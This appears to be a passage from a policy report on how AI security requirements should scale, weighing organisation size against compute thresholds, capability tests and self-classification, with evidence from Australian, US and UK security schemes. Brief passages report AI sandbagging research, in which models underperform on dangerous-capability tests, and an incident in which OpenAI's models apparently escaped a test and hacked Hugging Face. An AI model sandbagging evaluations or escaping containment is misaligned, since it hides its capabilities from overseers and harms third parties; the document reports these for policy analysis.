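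Cline's case also supports the argument from resources. The fix was easy, since Cline removed the dangerous agent within half an hour once it attended to the problem. But it lacked someone who reliably read security reports. A higher tier would have required a process for this, but a small company would still have needed a person to run it. Cline had raised $27 million in July 2025, according to Sacra, so it could probably have paid for one, but a project that one person runs at weekends could not.

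The DeepSeek case is weak evidence for scaling controls by either organisation size or system risk, because every framework described here would have required DeepSeek to restrict access to a database of private chats. DeepSeek failed to take this basic measure, and a better rule for choosing its tier wouldn't have changed that.

Basic failures also seem common among people who run OpenClaw. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies the weaknesses in a collection of OpenClaw security reports. Access problems, such as weak logins and excessive permissions, made up 35.3%, and exposed systems or data another 18.4%. Injection attacks, which include prompt injection, made up 16.7%. So more than half of the weaknesses were kinds that security teams dealt with long before language models.

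### Large organisations miss basic measures too

The intruder went undetected for about five months at Salesloft, a company big enough to employ security staff. Salesloft's repairs afterwards were mostly basic: replacing credentials, removing unnecessary privileges, improving logs and strengthening logins. Every tier of every scheme discussed here includes some form of access control.

Many of Drift's customers were also large. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, lost data through it. The intruder used valid tokens rather than an unsecured system like the one DeepSeek had left exposed. But the data stolen from several companies included support tickets, into which customers sometimes paste passwords and keys. A company can reduce that risk by deleting such secrets and limiting which records a chatbot can read. Both are basic ways to restrict access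 to sensitive data, which even IG1 requires.

Customers' losses depended more on what they had connected to Drift than on their size. The software company Elastic found that its customer records were unaffected and that the intruder could have reached only one email account. This fits the case for rating AI systems by their permissions.

These examples show that a large security budget doesn't guarantee basic security. But the losses at Salesloft and its customers all came from one intrusion, so they can't show whether large organisations make such mistakes more or less often than small ones.

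### Why a list of incidents can't give a rate

A list of AI security incidents cannot show how often small companies run dangerous systems, because it leaves out every system that did no harm. Suppose someone collected 100 incidents and found that small companies were responsible for 60. The list would omit the thousands of small companies whose chatbots harmlessly answer questions about opening hours, so the 60 incidents might have come from a total of 600 small companies or 600,000.

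The list is also biased towards famous systems. Wiz examined DeepSeek because its models had made it famous, and many researchers examined OpenClaw for the same reason. A small company with few users can have an equally open database for years without anyone writing about it. Lists of incidents therefore contain too many small organisations with large reach and too few with small reach. The five cases here are an even less representative sample, because people already cite them in the argument about size.

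Two different rates matter, and it is easy to confuse them:

share of small organisations with large reach = small organisations running a far-reaching AI system ÷ all small organisations running AI

share of far-reaching systems in small hands = far-reaching AI systems run by small organisations ÷ all far-reaching AI systems

Suppose 500,000 small organisations run AI and 500 of them have one far-reaching system each, while large organisations run another 500 such systems. A rule based on organisation size would suit 99.9% of the small organisations, but it would put half of the far-reaching systems, which could do the most damage, in too low a tier.

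People who agree about the facts still disagree about scaling by size, perhaps because those who mainly want to avoid burdening small companies focus on the 0.1%, while those who want to prevent the worst incidents focus on the 50%. The low figure also means that an exception for far-reaching systems would affect few companies, but a regulator would need something other than headcount to identify those 500 companies.

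### What people have counted

Several partial counts exist, more of them for OpenClaw than for any other system. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the first day of scanning found more than 40,000 copies exposed to the internet, and that 35.4% of the copies observed were vulnerable. If that share applied to the first 40,000, about 14,000 were vulnerable. *ASTELD* (2026), a later paper, cites more than 500,000 internet-facing copies, of which over 30,000 had material security risks and over 15,000 were open to a direct attack.

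The two counts of copies open to attack are similar, at around 14,000 and 15,000, but they make up 35% and 3% of their respective totals. The totals came from different scans at different times and may define an exposed copy differently, so quoting only one of the percentages could mislead by a factor of ten. Both sources count a copy on a hobbyist's laptop the same as one on a bank's server, because neither sorts the copies by who runs them.

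Incident databases could help researchers study organisation size. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, deployers and victims of the Cline incident by name, so a researcher could look up each one's headcount at the time. Doing this across incidents would show which sizes of organisation appear most often among known failures, but not how many similar organisations had no incident.

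The UK survey discussed earlier avoids this problem because it covers businesses with and without incidents, but its AI figures describe adoption and security practices, not the systems' reach. A florist with a chatbot and a company like Cline would both count as small businesses that use AI. Measuring reach would require asking suppliers how many customers rely on their AI systems and what those systems can change.

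Public software collections come closest to a direct measure of reach, because they show which packages depend on which others. Willison cites an outside count of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM. About 88% of them had no version restriction that would have kept out the tampered versions.

PyPI also gives some idea of how rare this reach is. People create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day, or 255,000 to 292,000 a year, and very few can ever have thousands of other packages depending on them. Even if only one in 10,000 did, each year's new projects would eventually include 25 to 29 packages like LiteLLM. But these figures cover all Python software, not just AI, and don't show who makes it.

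The missing study would be fairly simple for open-source AI. A researcher could take the 500 AI packages with the most dependents and record the size of the team or organisation that maintains each one. This would estimate the share of far-reaching packages maintained by small organisations, without waiting for any of the packages to fail. It would miss commercial products like Drift, whose customer lists are usually private. There seems to be no public count of these products' reach by company size, so nobody can currently say whether small companies run 5% or 50% of the far-reaching ones.

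### When large companies depend on small suppliers

A supplier's reach includes the reach of everything that depends on it. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains this with the clean source principle, under which anything a secure system depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. Salesloft kept credentials for its cloud systems in GitHub, so those systems were only as safe as the GitHub account. Customers who connected Drift made the security of their own records depend on Salesloft's.

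Attackers compromised a scanner, used it to get into LiteLLM, and through LiteLLM could reach other companies' products. Some of those companies had never chosen to use LiteLLM, because it came inside an agent framework or another tool they had installed. Under a scheme based on size, the ten-person supplier would face much lighter requirements than a multinational, even though a break-in at the supplier could give attackers direct access to the multinational.

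The customer can still protect itself. According to PyPI, 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs took whatever version was newest, so at least half did not. PyPI also recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases. The tampered versions were available for less than three hours, so a three-day wait, with an exemption for urgent security fixes, would have avoided them. A defender of scaling by size could therefore argue that large customers should take these precautions and that small suppliers should not face extra controls.

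That answer works for a large company with a security team, but not for the small companies that also install the library. It also requires thousands of customers to guard against a mistake that one supplier could prevent. LiteLLM, a ten-person company, reduced the risk for all of its users by separating its scanner from its publishing credentials, and took a few days to start that work. If a supplier can't pay for such work, its large customers have a good reason to help. GitHub runs a fund that supports this work in open-source projects, and OpenClaw's maintainers have taken part.

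Large reach may also become more common among small teams. Garry Tan, an investor quoted by the United Nations University, described OpenClaw as built "essentially solo with AI agents". If agents let one person do the work of a department, headcount will become a weaker indicator of how far a company's software can reach. That reach can also grow quickly. Cline's installs grew fivefold in ten months, and OpenClaw went from a weekend project to millions of downloads in about three months. A regulator that checked company size once a year could have missed OpenClaw's entire rise, while a weekly check of downloads and dependent packages would have caught it.

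## Whether compute, capability tests and self-classification measure risk

A framework that scales controls by risk has to measure risk, which nobody can do directly. Legislators use training compute as a proxy, developers test what their models can do, and organisations that deploy AI mostly rate the risk of their own systems. Headcount and revenue are much easier to check, so these measures are justified only if they indicate risk much more accurately.

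### Where the compute thresholds come from

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For an ordinary language model, the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that the model poses systemic risk because this is above its threshold of 10^25, but California's SB 53 wouldn't treat it as a frontier model because its threshold is 10^26.

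Both thresholds date from a period when developers improved models mainly by adding compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute thresholds appealed to lawmakers. Researchers had found that performance improves predictably with more compute and data, so officials could roughly predict a model's capability from the size of its training run. Large runs also need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can track. And because only rich companies could afford such runs, the rules would not affect startups and ordinary users. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the 10^26 figure two years before SB 53 did, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

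The European Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold, and it must keep the criteria up to date. SB 53 has no such provision, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is outside its definition regardless of what the model can do.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on this point from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

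Anthropic probably still counts as a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, considers the statement consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more. But in the text of SB 53, as State of California enacted it, most duties apply to frontier models rather than to everything a frontier developer makes. For a Claude model below the threshold, this has several effects:

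- Anthropic's published safety framework doesn't have to cover it.
- The clause on securing unreleased weights doesn't apply, because the law defines a model weight as a number in a frontier model.
- Anthropic can release it without a transparency report.
- The law encourages Anthropic to report safety incidents that involve it, but doesn't require this.

Anthropic publishes much of this information anyway. The gap matters more for a competitor that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, because it isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, even if it has $5 billion in revenue and a model as good as Anthropic's.

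### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

The main reason for the gap is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on one scale so that they could compare models from different years, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is:

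compute needed = original compute ÷ 6^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 15 months. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used an older, slower estimate of threefold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 50 months |
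| Sixfold | 15 months | 31 months |

This also changes who can afford to build the model. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 would cost about $14 million, which many startups can raise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before.

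These figures probably overstate how quickly small developers can catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one design makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. A developer with a small budget would then get only part of the sixfold gain. But even at half the estimated rate, a threshold written into law in 2025 would be badly out of date before 2030.

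### Reasoning and distillation

Two other techniques improve a model without adding much to the total that SB 53 counts. The first is letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A model with 200 billion weights uses roughly 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a million tokens of reasoning would take about 4 × 10^17. It would take 250 million such runs to reach 10^26 operations, and the law wouldn't count any of them because they aren't training.

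The effect on capability can be large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers started doing more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so it covers part of this change.

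The other technique is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model compares two copies of an existing model with 32 billion weights, one improved with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other with examples that R1 had written. On a difficult mathematics exam, the copy trained with reinforcement learning got 47% of the answers right, and the copy trained on R1's examples got 73%. SB 53 counts the compute that went into the original model and into later changes, but doesn't mention the compute that went into the stronger model whose outputs were used. A distilled model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability and stay far below the threshold.

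### What compute is still good for

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept these criticisms and still prefer compute to the alternatives. A developer knows before training whether a rule will apply, which leaves time to put security in place before the weights exist. An inspector can check the amount of compute against chip records and electricity bills without judging whether a model is dangerous. California's yearly review of SB 53 must look for definitions that are simple, verifiable and possible to apply early, and few measures besides compute meet all three criteria.

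Only someone with access to the developer's records can easily check the compute figure, though. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, which he considered about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that most of this year's Claude models were below 10^26 FLOPs and that public estimates had typically been too high. If well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, a regulator can't rely on published estimates.

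Sacks's main concern was that a threshold of 10^25 would impose costs on smaller developers and help their richer competitors. This is a good objection to giving every model above the threshold the heaviest duties, but a much weaker one to only requiring developers to run some tests and report the results. Compute seems best suited to this second role, because it easily identifies models that someone should examine but is a poor guide to how much security each one needs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements SB 53, so the state could still move in this direction.

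Developers have also discussed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that each company adopt limits based partly on loss, and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a loss threshold would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan points out is where models learn to write code and solve science problems. A law based on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful to an attacker.

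### How a test result triggers a security tier

Capability tests measure the dangerous ability itself. The developer chooses a cut-off score in advance for each capability threshold. The stronger security tier applies if the model scores above the cut-off, or if the developer can't rule out that it would.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one such test in a technical report. Novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds:

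uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind in 2025, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold, so it activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

Small trials measure uplift imprecisely. Suppose 20 people work without the model and four succeed, while 20 work with it and eight succeed. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +48, so the model might give an attacker no help or a great deal. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between about 11 and 29 points. A trial that size would take far more money and time, and the developer would have to repeat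 it for later models.

### When a low score is misleading

A test can also underestimate a model's abilities because the testers didn't fully draw them out, a problem known as under-elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, examines improvements made to a finished model, such as better prompts, access to tools and extra fine-tuning. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning for such improvements typically cost less than 1% of what the original training did.

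Under-elicitation matters especially for security tiers. A developer might test a model for three weeks before release, but a thief could keep the stolen weights for years, use tools invented after the test, and remove the model's safety training. The developer therefore has to estimate what the thief could get the model to do, which is likely to be more than it did in the test.

A model may also perform below its ability on a capability test. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be prompted to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on general ones. A low score on dangerous subjects may therefore understate a model's ability even when its general score is normal, although the experiment doesn't show that models underperform without being told to.

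### Tests that run out of room

Recent models have made the reverse problem more common, because they score too high for tests to measure their ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of its existing tests.

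A result like that is enough to show that a model has passed a low threshold. But if SL3 were appropriate for a model that can work for 16 hours and SL4 for one that can work for 100, the developer couldn't use the test to choose between the two levels.

Developers then fall back on judgement and internal evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR notes that the report depends heavily on evidence the public can't see, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that research is accelerating. METR's reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access makes an outside review more useful, but researchers without it can't repeat the analysis.

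In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its process for deciding was breaking down and wasn't on track to produce the right answer reliably for Opus 5. A developer can choose the correct tier for several models in a row with a method that will fail on the next one.

### Results that arrive late

Even an accurate test can be run only after the developer has trained at least an early version of the model. Public reports come later still. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers that delay long at the current pace of progress. Anthropic's report included an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could replace the company's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

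Testing can itself be dangerous. This summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Security controls that applied only after the test would have come too late. California's SB 53 didn't cover the incident (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

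The sensible response is to set the tier from a forecast, then lower it if the test results justify doing so. A developer can use pretraining loss to predict how capable a model will be, then secure the weights for the upper end of that prediction before tests for dangerous capabilities begin. It would sometimes pay for protection it didn't need. That is a smaller mistake than leaving weights exposed for several months, because a developer can relax its security later but can't recover a stolen copy.

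### The incentive to stop looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection, that developers will avoid tests whose results bring new duties, also applies to how thoroughly a developer tests. Better prompts, more attempts and more fine-tuning usually raise a model's best score. A developer that wants to stay in the lower tier can therefore run every test the law requires but stop early. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't easily distinguish an incomplete test from a thorough test of a weaker model.

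A law can reduce this incentive by making someone else responsible for the test. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for the state to establish baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Independent testers would have less reason than the developer to want a low score. They would still need enough time and access to find the most a model can do, and a developer that pays them could choose lenient ones.

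### How consistently people classify their own systems

Most organisations don't train models, so they can't use compute or capability tests to work out which tier their systems belong in. They have to read a description and decide whether their system fits it. The best-known evidence on how well this works comes from appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI. In 2023 it classified 106 business AI systems under drafts of the EU AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%.

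The share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety, where a mistake could hurt people. The EU has since changed the text, and its new definition of a safety component should settle some of the product cases. But the exemption for narrow procedural tasks requires another judgement. For example, a program that sorts job applications by date is clearly exempt, but one that also groups them by relevance is harder to classify.

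Organisations may also overestimate their systems' risk. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI startups, in which appliedAI took part, 33% expected their systems to be high-risk, whereas the European Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be. The startups may still have been right, because startups may build riskier products than average, and those that feared the law may have been more likely to answer.

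Nobody can yet calculate how often companies misjudge whether their systems are high-risk under EU rules. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so there are almost no official decisions to compare with companies' own ratings. Existing studies measure doubt and disagreement, and confident mistakes could be more or less common than either.

Self-classification can make it hard to tell whether organisations are complying with a law. Since 2023, New York City employers have had to publish a bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. Each employer decides whether its software does this. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such software, and some may have decided that the law didn't apply because a manager made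 the final decision. The researchers couldn't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, and an inspector would have the same difficulty.

Experts' ratings also vary, even with a detailed scoring system. Security teams use CVSS to rate how serious a software flaw is. When Julia Wunder and colleagues (2023) asked 59 CVSS users to rate the same flaws a second time, 68% changed their severity ratings. CVSS rates flaws rather than whole AI systems, but its users answer fairly narrow questions. An organisation deciding whether its chatbot makes "consequential decisions" has much less guidance.

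### Which mistakes matter more

Each measure makes both kinds of mistake, but it makes them about different systems.

| Measure | Dangerous systems it can leave under-protected | Harmless systems it can burden |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Efficient and distilled models, and applications with wide access | Large models without dangerous abilities |
| Capability tests | Models tested too lightly or too late | Models that a cautious developer couldn't clear |
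| Self-classification | Systems whose owners underrate them or never review the rating | Systems whose owners choose the higher tier when unsure |
| Headcount | Far-reaching systems run by small teams | Minor tools in large organisations |
| Revenue | Capable models from developers with few sales | Few under SB 53, because the compute threshold comes first |

Headcount and revenue look like better measures of risk than they are because they are easy to measure. An official can correctly count the twelve employees of the company with the coding agent and still put it in the wrong tier. A risk rating is less precise, but it is meant to measure risk, so better methods can improve it.

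Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and small organisations run half of them. A rule based on headcount would under-protect those ten. If owners rated their own systems instead, and missed 20% of the dangerous ones and overrated 10% of the rest, four systems would be under-protected and 98 harmless ones would get controls they don't need. Adding a second, independent rater with the same error rates and using the higher of the two ratings would cut the missed systems to about one but raise the overrated ones to 186. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra controls cost. At $10,000 per system, controls for the 88 additional overrated systems would cost $880,000. A hijacked coding agent could do more damage than that to 40,000 customers.

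Two raters who rely on the same vague description will often make the same mistake, so the real improvement would be smaller. Replacing the vague questions with facts that someone can look up would help more. People can argue about whether a coding agent is a "high-value target", but its access settings show whether it can change other companies' code. An auditor or a customer can check those settings in a few minutes, so they are nearly as easy to verify as headcount and a much better guide to what an attacker could do.

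## Whether organisations reach their tier, and whether higher tiers prevent breaches

Ordinary computer security offers useful evidence on whether organisations reach their tiers and whether those tiers stop attacks. For AI, there is very little.

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence on each question, from weakest to strongest.

| Question | Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
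|---|---|---|---|
| Do organisations reach their tier? | Grades of published policies | What an organisation has promised | Practice may be better or worse |
| | Self-reported surveys | How many organisations think they have reached it | People overrate their own security |
| | Outside audits | What is really in place | Auditors check few organisations, rarely a random sample |
| Do higher tiers prevent breaches? | Models with assumed effects | What follows from the assumptions | The model can't find that a tier fails |
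| | Matching controls to attack techniques | Which techniques a tier addresses | It counts no breaches |
| | Comparing insurance claims | Whether organisations with the controls suffer less | Careful organisations may choose the controls |
| | Randomised trials | Whether the controls themselves reduce breaches | They are expensive and need many organisations |

### Matching controls to attacks on paper

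CIS bases its confidence in IG1, its lowest tier, on the Community Defense Model. CIS (2021) released version 2.0 that September. The model uses MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. CIS used industry reports to identify the techniques involved in five common types of attack, then checked which of its safeguards defend against each technique.

| Share of techniques defended against | IG1 (56 safeguards) | All 153 safeguards |
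|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 78% | 92% |
| The five common attack types together | 77% | 91% |
| The whole catalogue | 74% | 86% |

On this measure, the other 97 safeguards add only 14 percentage points against ransomware. This supports starting with the short list, as CIS argues.

IG1 can block 78% of techniques and still stop many more or many fewer than 78% of attacks, depending on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose a ransomware attack takes five steps, and IG1 fully blocks 78% of the techniques available at each step. If the attacker picks one technique per step at random, about 0.05% of attacks get through. If the attacker can try ten techniques at each step, about 65% get through. The model also assumes that the company has put every safeguard in place properly.

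The result for web applications shows another limit. CIS says IG1 defends against 86% of the techniques used to hack them, although IG1 has no safeguards on application security. The figure is probably this high because the catalogue mostly describes what intruders do inside a network, so a flaw in the application's own code counts as one technique among many. That technique may matter more than the rest to a company that sells software.

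The model also predates CIS's AI guides by more than four years, so its percentages don't measure how well IG1 protects an AI agent from hidden instructions.

A more recent model does cover AI, but it is weaker evidence. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, describe five levels of maturity for companies whose staff use personal AI accounts at work. They score each level by how many of seven families of technical control it includes, such as tools that stop confidential files from leaving the company:

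control score = families in use ÷ 7

remaining gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × control score)

The gap is the share of existing AI guidance that a company can't enforce on personal accounts. Bello and Hastings assigned more control families to each higher level, so the control score rises "by construction" from 0% at Level 1 to 100% at Level 5. As a result, the gap falls from 0.77 to 0.08. It still fell when they tried other values for some of their assumptions, because their equations make a fall inevitable.

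Bello and Hastings call their model deterministic rather than empirical, and propose a laboratory experiment to replace its assumed numbers with measured ones. Their conclusion that banning personal AI tools leaves most of the risk in place is plausible, but it follows from their assumption that a ban includes no technical controls. CIS's mapping is more informative because it could have produced an unfavourable result, such as IG1 covering only 30% of ransomware techniques.

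### How many Australian government bodies reach their level

Australia has some of the best public figures on whether organisations reach a required tier. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also advises on cyber security, published the Essential Eight in 2017. Each of its eight protective strategies is graded from Maturity Level 0 to 3, and an organisation's overall level is the lowest of its eight grades.

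According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 22% of federal government bodies had reached Level 2 or higher overall by June 2025.

| Share of bodies at Level 2 or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
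| Hardening user applications | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Allowing only approved software to run | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restricting administrator privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| **All eight** | **25%** | **15%** | **22%** |

Level 2 has been compulsory since July 2022 for one class of body, which includes government departments. Of the 180 bodies that answered the survey, 101 were in this class, and the other 79 were only encouraged to take part. The 22% that reached Level 2 is about 40 bodies. Even if all 40 were in the compulsory class, around 60% of that class would have missed a target that had applied for three years.

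The main obstacle was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Only 34% of bodies reached Level 2 on it, so the overall figure couldn't be higher than that. About two thirds of those bodies had also reached Level 2 in the other seven areas. A body that fails overall may fall short in one area or in all eight, and the overall grade doesn't show which.

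ASD made Level 2 harder in November 2023, mainly in response to new methods of attack, so the fall from 25% to 15% doesn't mean that security got worse. For example, ASD stopped accepting weak second factors such as security questions, and required phishing-resistant authentication. Many bodies that had done nothing wrong no longer met Level 2. AI frameworks will probably have this problem more often, because attacks on AI are changing faster. To measure progress, a regulator would have to score organisations against both the old and new versions for a year or two.

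These figures are also mostly self-reported. ASD's own specialists carried out only seven full maturity assessments that year. ASD also scans government systems from the outside. In May 2025, only 4% of bodies had effective encryption on at least 90% of their web servers. The share of all servers with effective encryption fell from 35% to 32% in a year, mostly because ASD had become better at finding neglected servers.

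Old technology and a lack of money explain part of the shortfall. In the survey, 59% of bodies said outdated technology had affected their ability to apply the Essential Eight. They most often kept it because they had no dedicated funding or no workable replacement. A twelve-person AI company usually has newer systems, which should make some controls easier to apply, but it has even less money for them.

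Australia is now replacing the scheme with the ASD Essentials, which ASD launched in October 2026 with separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services. There is no AI chapter yet, although ASD offers separate AI guidance. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) explains that the new scheme describes outcomes instead of fixed technical controls and rates each area of an organisation separately. Separate ratings should make weak areas easier to find.

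They will also be harder to check. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that asking whether an organisation's security works is better than the old question of whether it had ticked the box, but that the new question needs someone qualified to answer it. Australia has just over 400 government-registered assessors, who mostly serve government and large companies. According to Lisay (2026), in *Essential Eight maturity ratings will not carry over to ASD's new cyber framework*, ratings under the old scheme won't convert to the new one, so the series in the table will eventually end.

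### When an outsider checks the score

US defence contracting provides direct evidence of how inaccurate self-assessment can be. Contractors that handle sensitive information have to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, and for years they scored themselves. A perfect score is 110. Contractors lose one, three or five points for each requirement they don't meet, so one with almost nothing in place can score as low as −203.

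The software company MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant put its score at −142, which is 246 points lower, or almost four fifths of the whole scale. According to the US Department of Justice, which announced a $4.6 million settlement with the company in March 2025, MORSECORP didn't correct its official score until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena.

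MORSECORP is an extreme case that came to light through a legal dispute, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is. A 2019 audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General provides slightly broader evidence. The auditors visited nine contractors and found weaknesses at all of them, including missing multi-factor authentication, weak passwords and known but unfixed flaws. Nine contractors are too few for a reliable rate, but finding problems at all nine would be surprising if most contractors complied.

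The department created CMMC, the certification scheme discussed earlier, partly because of these findings. CMMC Level 2 keeps the same 110 requirements and adds an outside assessment for many contractors, which the department planned to phase in from November 2026. The scheme could soon produce much better evidence, because the department already has contractors' own scores and will have an assessor's result for many of the same companies. Publishing the average difference by company size would show whether small contractors overrate themselves more than large ones do.

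That figure would also be useful for AI. Most companies that adopt OWASP's AISVS will probably assess their own compliance. If defence contractors get their own scores badly wrong on fairly concrete requirements such as password rules, companies are unlikely to do better on newer ones, such as properly isolating an agent's tools.

### Fewer claims among certified organisations

The evidence so far covers whether organisations have the controls. Testing whether the controls prevent breaches requires counting breaches, which insurers have a reason to do.

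The best-known figures are for the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers five areas of basic technical security and has two levels. The first is a self-assessment that a certification body verifies. The second, Cyber Essentials Plus, requires the same controls, but an independent tester examines a sample of the organisation's systems.

DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. When the evaluation came out in October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, gave a newer figure in her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, saying that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. She presented this as proof that the scheme improves security.

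Organisations that seek a certificate may have been safer to begin with, so the official figure doesn't prove that certification works. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, and that careful companies make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%. If every certified company is careful, but only a tenth of the uncertified ones are, the claim rates will be 1% for certified companies and 4.6% for uncertified ones. Certified companies would then make 78% fewer claims, almost the same as the official figure.

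There are good reasons to suspect some effect of this kind. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate at the end of February 2024, out of more than 5 million that were eligible. With fewer than 1% taking part, those that do are unlikely to be typical. DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never used it. The users rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the others at 3.7. Most users also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the certificate. The evaluators noted that such organisations may already be more inclined towards security, and may also be overconfident about what they would have done.

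Still, the scheme probably does some good. The controls address the weaknesses that criminals use most, and selection would have to be very strong to explain all of a gap of 80% or 92%. The evaluation also cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, though that study, like CIS's model, counts weaknesses rather than breaches.

The minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to get the certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers, but the evaluation supports this claim less well. Among users surveyed about managing supplier risk through the scheme, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents, and 57% found it too difficult to tell. Incidents may have fallen without many people noticing, but a survey can't establish that.

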